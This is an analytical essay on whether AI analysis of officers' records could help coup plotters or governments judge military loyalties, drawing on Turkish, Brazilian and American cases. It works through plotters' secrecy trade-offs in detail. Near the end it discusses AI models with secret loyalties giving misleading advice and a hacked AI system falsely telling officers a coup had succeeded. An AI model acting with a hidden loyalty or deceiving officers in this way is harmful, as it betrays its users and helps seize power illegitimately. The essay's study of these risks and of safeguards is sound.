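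Traces can miss a plot because conspirators keep their most important conversations off the record, as Aldemir did. Bellingcat's *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016) shows officers exchanging updates from about 21:15 on 15 July, but that was some seven hours after O.K. had reached MİT, when the coup was under way and they had little left to hide. The best reply is that the analyst is looking for opinions and friendships, which show up in years of ordinary messages, and no officer can avoid using his phone for a whole career. Such traces exist, but they are only modestly related to conduct. An informant also can't report a decision that an officer hasn't yet made. O.K. said that he "froze" when Aldemir told him the plan, and a close friend might have been no better than an analyst at predicting what he did next.

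Most plotters would struggle to get the data because other people hold it. The Turkish navy's scoring unit could openly write to public bodies for it because it had its commander's orders, but a colonel plotting against the government could not. Some plotters, however, already hold jobs that could give them access. One of the Brazilian colonels worked in army intelligence, and a president planning a self-coup could order a study of his officers and call it protection against a coup. The premise that plotters can get the data is therefore much more plausible for leaders than for their challengers.

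A model that looks 90% accurate at reading the traces can still be wrong about most of the officers it flags. But the fair comparison is with the people it would replace, and Aldemir misjudged O.K. even though he knew him personally.

### Whether reading is safer than asking

An officer who is asked to join a coup can report it the same afternoon or change sides later. Data analysis looks almost free of risk because it doesn't involve approaching anyone who could do either.

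However, many personnel and communications systems record who searched for what. If a plotter sounds out someone in conversation, the only evidence is that person's memory, and the plotter can later say that it was a joke or a misunderstanding. A search log is harder to explain away and may last for years. It could show, for example, that he looked up the commander of the guard force, the signals chief and the head of the airfield in one evening, even if none of them knows of his interest. Unless the plotter does everything himself, the people who fetch the data and run the model also know enough to betray him.

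A rough calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose again that each person who learns of the plot has a 5% chance of reporting it. Suppose also that the analysis requires two helpers, and that there is a 20% chance somebody notices the searches and understands their purpose.

| Approach | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|
| Three conversations with officers, no analysis | 86% |
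| Analysis alone | 72% |
| Analysis, then ten conversations | 43% |
| Forty conversations, no analysis | 13% |

On these numbers, the analysis alone is as dangerous to a plotter as six or seven conversations. It helps a plotter who can then approach ten officers instead of forty, but it only adds danger to a plot among three old friends. The result depends heavily on the 20% chance of discovery through the logs. If nobody ever examines the logs, the plot stays secret 90% of the time after the analysis alone. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the plot stays secret 45% of the time after the analysis alone, and 27% of the time if ten conversations follow.

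Search logs may not expose a plotter, because most searches look innocent. A personnel officer opens files every day, and reading a general's published speeches leaves no record inside the forces. An auditor who notices an unusual search may put it down to curiosity, but an officer who has heard a plotter say that blood will be shed can't mistake what he meant. For a large plot, reading data is therefore probably safer than asking officers, provided that the plotter has an ordinary reason to see the data. Many plotters have no such reason, and even those who do must eventually speak to someone.

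### Whether knowing is enough without a promise

A conversation with a plotter can change an officer in ways that a prediction about him can't, because he never hears about the prediction. After the conversation, he knows that the plot exists, that the plotter is counting on him and perhaps that others have agreed. If he says yes and doesn't report the plot, he has also committed a crime, which gives him a stake in its success.

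This matters most when each officer will act only if he expects the others to. Suppose a coup succeeds if three colonels all act, and each, like the mildly favourable officer in the earlier example, will act only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75%. A plotter's model correctly predicts that all three would join if they expected the others to. But the colonels haven't seen the model, and each thinks the other two each have a 50% chance of acting. He therefore puts the chance that both will act at 25%, so all three stay in barracks.

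If the three colonels meet and promise to act, and each thinks the other two are each 90% likely to keep their word, he puts the chance that both will act at 81%, and all three join. At 85%, the chance is only 72%, and none of them joins. The promises have to be reliable, but the colonels' political views don't have to change. The plotter could try to get the same effect by telling each colonel what the model had found about the other two, but that would require the conversations the analysis was supposed to replace, and the colonels would have little reason to believe him.

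Officers can break their promises to plotters, and an officer who hears about a plot can turn against it and endanger it. General Fromm may have had Stauffenberg shot in July 1944 partly because Stauffenberg could have testified about how much Fromm knew.

A better defence of the premise is that plotters need no promise from an officer who will obey orders or do nothing. Hase never asked Remer for one, and for two and a half hours Remer's battalion did as Hase wanted. Most soldiers in most coups only have to stay where they are. Plotters only need to predict correctly what these people will do, and asking them for a promise would be pointless as well as dangerous.

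Data analysis alone isn't enough for a plotter who needs officers to act before the result is clear. It might help the plotter choose them, but someone still has to recruit them and tell them the time, the target and who else is coming.

### A plotter with every message and no contacts

A hypothetical plotter has a perfect record of every message officers have ever sent and an AI model that reads it without error, but he doesn't know any of the officers personally.

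He would know a great deal about past friendships, grievances and debts, and he might find ten commanders who despise the president. But he would still have missed the conversation in Aldemir's car, and he could predict how any of the ten would react to tomorrow's news only from how they had reacted before.

The plotter's main trouble would begin when he wanted the ten commanders to act. Each would receive a proposal of treason from a stranger who knew his private opinions. A sensible officer would suspect a trap like the one Nhu tried on his generals in Saigon. With nobody to vouch for the plotter, the most disaffected commander might report him first, to be safe.

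The same record would be far more useful to a sitting leader, who can transfer officers without winning their trust or explaining why. Before a self-coup, he could spend a year moving commanders whose loyalty he doubted away from the capital and replacing them with apparently compliant ones. He would lose some good officers through mistakes, but being posted to a distant garrison would not reveal the plot to them. He would still need some people to carry out unlawful orders, and the record could not guarantee that they would.

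### A plotter with three colonels and no data

Now suppose the plotter has no data or AI, but three colonels trust him completely. Each commands troops near the capital and has agreed to use them in the coup.

These three colonels could start a coup tonight, since a few dozen soldiers have sometimes been enough. They can also learn more as they go, for example by visiting the guard force and noticing that it has cancelled leave, or by hearing over dinner that its commander has quarrelled with the president. If each colonel can vouch for three more officers, the plot has a dozen members without anyone approaching a stranger.

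Informants inside the forces know only their own circle. The Brazilian colonels of 2022 invited only men from the Special Forces to their meeting, and people who have served together often share the same mistaken beliefs about everyone else. If three friends agree that the army is with them, they may all be relying on the same guess. One of them may also lose his nerve or go to the authorities, as O.K. did.

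The three colonels can attempt a coup but may badly misjudge it, while a plotter who has only officers' messages might judge it well but have no way to begin. Analysis would be most useful to the colonels for checking their opinions of officers they have never met, though they would learn little from it about one another.

### Which functions analysis could take over

| What an informant supplies | How far analysis could replace it |
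|---|---|
| Careers, postings and known associates | Could take over, given the records |
| Opinions expressed in writing | Could take over much of the reading, but not the judgement of whether the writer meant it |
| Judgement of character | Could narrow down the candidates |
| News of sudden changes | Could narrow down where to look, if the change leaves a prompt record |
| Private talk that leaves no record | Could not perform |
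| Vouching for a colleague | Could not perform |
| Testing and creating commitment | Could not perform |

Vouching is in the last group even if a model's estimate is more accurate than a friend's. Remer took Hagen's word seriously because he knew and trusted him, and because Hagen would have suffered for a mistake. A model's score does not give a nervous officer that assurance about the man approaching him.

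The Stasi's figures suggest that the largest savings would be in the time handlers spent meeting informants and writing up what they said. A model could sort much of that material and compare it with personnel files. A security service might then manage with fewer handlers, or with informants only in the units that matter most, though it would still want informants in places like the waiting room at the aviation school.

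The most worrying effect for a government trying to detect a plot is that fewer officers would hear about it in advance. In the illustration above, cutting the number of approaches from forty to ten lowers the chance that the plot comes to light from 87% to 57%, and almost a third of that remaining risk comes from the analysis itself. A government that never checks who is searching its personnel records would lose that part of its chance of detecting the plot.

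## Who could obtain the data, and what restrains them

Sitting leaders have the widest access to data on officers because they have an apparently lawful reason to ask for it, but others could obtain some of it too.

| Position | Data within reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting leader planning a self-coup | Personnel files, vetting results and, through the security services, some communications | Depends on subordinates to collect and interpret them |
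| Security or counterintelligence chief | Vetting results, investigations, informants' reports | Usually cannot move commanders or troops |
| Faction of officers | Whatever its members' jobs open to them, and what they know of their colleagues | Wider searches look odd |
| AI company or foreign state | Public, stolen or purchased data, and for a company whatever its contracts let it see | Little access to internal files, and no authority over officers |

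A security chief who handles the raw reports may know more than the leader and can leave his own friends out of the summary.

A foreign state has little access to internal files, but a lot of useful data is available elsewhere. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, describes how data about American military personnel can come from public websites, thefts or data brokers, who sell it from anywhere in the world. AI makes it faster to combine this data into a profile of one person. Eight of the ten military bodies that GAO examined had not assessed the threat across all the required areas of security. GAO was worried about ships, staff and families, not coups, and according to research it cites, adversaries could use such data for blackmail. Blackmail seems a more likely use than predicting whom an officer would obey, because most of the data has little to do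 with his loyalties.

An AI company could learn more if its models do military work. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (US Department of War, 2026) includes a project to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading American models at every classification level. How much the companies can see depends on their contracts and on where the models run. But a company might influence an analysis without seeing the files. Davidson and colleagues warn that a model with a secret loyalty could give misleading advice to opponents of whoever it secretly serves. It could, for example, falsely warn them that a loyal general was plotting against them.

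### Security vetting and coup prevention

Governments have lawful reasons to hold much of this data. An army needs to know if an officer with access to secrets has unexplained money or hidden foreign contacts. The United States used to investigate people before clearing them and then generally not check them again for five years or more, according to Defense One (2021). By October 2021 the Pentagon had put all its personnel under "continuous vetting", which raises an alert when someone is arrested, for example. The system began with criminal and terrorism checks, and the Department of War said at the time that it would add suspicious financial activity and foreign travel. Officials were still discussing whether to add social media.

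The Pentagon is now automating more of this work. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bringing them to a human. Biometric Update reports that the clearance agency, which also runs the polygraph project, has moved nearly $8 million of insider-threat research money into a new system for the centre that monitors trusted personnel.

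The Pentagon also plans automated vetting of the academics it funds, after its inspector general found that a staff of two could not check 27,000 research awards. Military Times reports that a January 2026 directive ordered the department's AI office to identify tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring". The plan does not cover officers, but such tools can go wrong. For example, a congressional committee's AI-assisted report named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, when the laboratory had supported only one. David Cattler, a former head of the clearance agency, defended automated vetting as a way to find patterns in large datasets, provided that human analysts judge context and intent. Outsiders cannot easily check how well the vetting works, because the Pentagon does not disclose its criteria or how it weights them.

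Rulers also screen officers to prevent coups, which can be legitimate. Spain's government had good reason to move suspect generals away from key posts in 1936. But an officer who would help overthrow the government can look the same in a file as one who would refuse to help it break the law, since neither is personally loyal to the leader. Removing both lowers the risk of a coup by the generals, but it also makes it easier for the leader to carry out a self-coup.

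### The January 2026 order on military data

In the same AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth authorised the department's chief digital and AI office to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. An office that refuses a request from the AI office must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. Each part of the department had 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a companion order that restructures Advana, the department's main analytics system, around a single "War Data Platform".

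Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* gives Hegseth's reasons. He said too much data was stuck in separate programs and databases, where the people who could use it never saw it, and that "data hoarding is now a national security risk". This is a reasonable complaint about an army whose supply and maintenance records don't connect. The strategy's seven named projects cover areas such as drone swarms, battle planning, intelligence and office work, and it describes none of them as a way to judge officers' loyalties.

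"Any" data is broad enough to include personnel files unless a statute or security rule protects them. A records office that thinks a request is improper now has a week to defend its refusal to a superior whose job is to speed up such requests.

Much of the early criticism was about which AI would see the data. In Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to giving Elon Musk's chatbot Grok access to classified material after users had generated sexualised images with it. For officers, the choice of chatbot matters less than the Biden administration's ban, also noted in the article, on military uses of AI that would violate constitutionally protected civil rights. The article said it was unclear whether the ban still applied.

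### Political screening of American officers

Recent screening of officers' views in the United States has relied on ordinary internet searches. In 2025 Hegseth and his aides ordered the services to search online for photos, videos and articles about the candidates whom boards of senior officers had chosen for promotion to one- and two-star rank. Hegseth's own staff then searched again. The fullest account is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Secret vetting and blocked promotions* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation based on interviews with 15 current and former officials. It found that Hegseth had blocked at least 40 senior officers in the first half of 2026, about half of them women or members of minorities. Those he removed included officers who had spoken publicly about the importance of diversity or strongly urged their troops to take the COVID vaccine.

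According to The New Republic's *Did Pete Hegseth Use Weird Internet Searches to Decide Who to Promote?*, staff also had to check whether officers had supported General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who has called President Trump a fascist. This is the reported criterion that comes closest to a test of personal loyalty. An unnamed official in NPR's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (2026) confirmed that Hegseth was weeding out senior officers he considered ideologically incompatible.

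The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called NPR's reporting "fake news" and said promotions were "apolitical and unbiased". The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Hit With Explosive Leak as Knives Come Out* reports that he later said Hegseth wanted the most senior officers to be committed to warfighting. Hegseth has long argued that earlier leaders promoted women and minority officers to jobs they had not earned, so in his view he is removing politics from the system. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, objects that officers may be facing punishment for faithfully carrying out the lawful policies of an earlier administration.

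These reports are not evidence that anyone is planning a self-coup. The criteria mostly concern past policies, and IBTimes UK's *'We Don't Want Second Class Citizens'* notes that it remains unclear whether the searches determined who was promoted. Staff looked up a limited number of candidates and printed what they found, but a language model could easily do the same for every officer in the forces.

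### How screening can backfire

A military can lose good officers through screening. Rear Admiral Stephen Barnett had led the clean-up of a fuel leak that contaminated drinking water in Hawaii, and the Navy's leaders considered him by far the best choice to run its bases. Hegseth picked their third choice, and Barnett is expected to retire. The Bulwark's *America's Generals Shouldn't Face Political Loyalty Tests* calls the difference between colonels who become generals and those who just miss out "razor thin", so the loss may often be smaller. The effect on young officers could matter more. Senator Jack Reed warns in Black Enterprise (2026) that they will wonder whether to go on serving.

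A search for public statements can also miss officers who hold the views it is meant to detect. Military officials told The New York Times that former captains of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships were especially vulnerable, because these ships carry public affairs sailors who had photographed them at diversity and vaccination events. Suppose 40 of 100 captains privately believe in the old policies, all 100 attended the required events, and 20 had a photographer on board. If belief is equally common among captains with and without a photographer, being flagged is no evidence of belief, and the search flags 8 believers and 12 non-believers while missing the other 32 believers.

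Officers will also learn to conceal more. Before recommending Barnett, the Navy reviewed his public record and described his digital footprint as "remarkably disciplined". His remarks had followed Pentagon policy at the time. In a letter dated 15 July (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Cory Booker point out that the Pentagon requires clearance for remarks officers make in their official capacity. If even approved remarks can end a career, an ambitious captain has good reason to avoid public remarks that a later government might dislike. That makes his record less useful to everyone, including investigators looking for real spies.

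The files can also outlast the people who ordered them. In 2021, when the Biden administration was looking for extremists in the ranks, conservatives accused it of purging right-wing speech. Five years later, Democrats were protesting about searches for support of diversity programmes. A new secretary could use his predecessor's list in reverse, promoting officers who had been blocked and distrusting those who had passed. A plotter who seized the ministry would also obtain its assessments of officers' loyalties. These might be badly wrong, as those of Turkey's FETÖ-Meter may have been, but he could do a lot of harm by acting on them before he discovered the errors.

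### Legal and administrative restraints

A government can ban political profiling. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned allows it or the record is part of authorised law enforcement. But an officer's speech at an official event may not count as an exercise of his own rights. An analyst can also infer an officer's views from his past assignments, schools and friends without recording any opinions.

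Limits on the purpose of a search have a similar weakness. Counterintelligence is a valid purpose for searching personnel files, and a leader preparing a self-coup would claim it as his. A stricter rule could allow searches only about a named suspect in an open investigation. That would prevent a search of the whole officer corps, but it would also prevent a security service from looking for a spy it had not yet identified.

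Promotion law gives American officers some protection. Under section 618 of Title 10 of the US Code, generally only the president can remove an officer at these ranks from a selection board's report. If the case for removal rests on information the board did not have, the officer has a right to see that information and respond. According to IBTimes UK, nobody has publicly established whether these requirements applied to Hegseth's decisions or whether he followed them. Cody Harnish, a military defence lawyer, told MS NOW that promotion law no longer serves a purpose if an officer can be judged unqualified for carrying out a lawful programme that the current secretary opposes.

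Some officers did not learn that they had been removed, so they had no chance to object. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would require Hegseth to give written justification and notification. If the written reason were false, a later inquiry could test it, though an official can always write a bland one.

Access logs are most useful when someone outside the searching office keeps and reads them, but they would be little help against Hegseth's reported method. According to MS NOW, as relayed by IBTimes UK, his office kept the results only on paper and gave instructions by telephone. The Daily Beast adds that the calls were meant to avoid a paper trail. Schatz and Booker have asked the inspector general for the written criteria, emails and legal reviews behind the removals, but investigators may have to rely on witnesses if the most important instructions were spoken.

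Dividing control of the records forces a plotter to involve more people. If each person who knows of a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it, as in the earlier illustration, a plot with two helpers would stay secret 90% of the time and a plot with eight would stay secret 66% of the time. A single data platform could reduce the number of helpers needed from eight to two. But scattered records also hinder honest investigators, who may need to connect an officer's debts in one database with his foreign travel in another.

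Divided authority over promotions has already had some effect. In the autumn of 2025 Hegseth ordered Daniel Driscoll, the Army secretary, to remove two Black and two female officers from a promotion list of 29. Driscoll repeatedly refused, and the following March Hegseth removed the names himself. Driscoll's refusal did not save the promotions, but it delayed the removals by months and made more people aware of what Hegseth was doing. Such a delay might matter much more to a leader in a hurry to carry out a self-coup.

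### Rules for AI systems

AI companies could refuse to let their models help with an illegitimate seizure of power. Davidson and colleagues recommend writing this into contracts with governments and into model specs, which describe how developers train a model to behave. They propose that models should obey the law and refuse to assist coups, and that government AI should not serve partisan interests. A ban on partisan use would cover a request to rank generals by their devotion to the president.

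Such a request is hard to recognise. Summarising a hundred officers' speeches and listing who served with whom are both ordinary staff work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some misuse looks much like legal activity and becomes visible only over many sessions. They therefore recommend that developers log how people use their models and review the patterns, taking account of each user's job. They also want models to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Most alerts would be false, because real plotters are rare, and reviewers who worked for the leader could ignore the true ones.

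Contracts have an advantage over internal policies because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. But a large customer can refuse to buy on those terms. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and said the department must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A fair argument for this is that voters elect governments, not AI companies.

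Under such a contract, a company could still refuse to help with the coup itself, since a coup is illegal. It would be harder to refuse to help sort officers by loyalty beforehand, because that may be lawful, or government lawyers may say it is. By the time the request is clearly illegal, the analysis of the officer corps could already be finished. A government could also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, with no supplier to object.

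Davidson and colleagues also recommend measures to spread knowledge and power. They want independent auditors to look for secret loyalties in AI models, legislatures to oversee how governments use AI, and developers to share strategic AI capabilities with several parties, so that a leader's opponents have advice as good as his. They also want whistleblowers protected, which would help a clerk who noticed an improper request for officers' files.

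They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that removing some of them would take other people's consent, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The second point is persuasive for officer profiling. A leader who inherits a finished loyalty file can use it immediately, while one who has to build it from nothing needs time and helpers, and may think better of it.

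### If machines replace soldiers

Davidson and colleagues think AI could eventually make officers' loyalties much less important. They argue that soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions now protects mature democracies from coups, but that a leader who commanded fully autonomous weapons would not need to persuade soldiers or find out what they thought. Automating only part of the army might be enough for a coup.

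To prevent this, they suggest that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Different officers could control separate groups of weapons, or an order to a large group could require approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto it. They also suggest buying the systems from several suppliers, fitting off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement, and, more tentatively, barring autonomous weapons from firing on the country's citizens.

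These safeguards would make human loyalties important again, but only those of a much smaller group. If three of five officials had to approve any large deployment, a plotter would need to understand five people instead of hundreds of officers, and could study each much more closely. The government would have the same reason to study them.

Human loyalties would become irrelevant only if machines replaced nearly everyone who could stop an order, including the people who maintain the weapons and pass on commands. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this would require far more capable AI than existed then. They expect militaries to be cautious about adopting it, though competition could lead them to move faster.

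One of their scenarios could happen sooner, because it needs only an army that relies heavily on AI for advice. Plotters hack the system that most officers use and have it tell them all at the same time that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters don't need to know what each officer believes, as long as enough officers trust the system and nobody tells them the truth in time.
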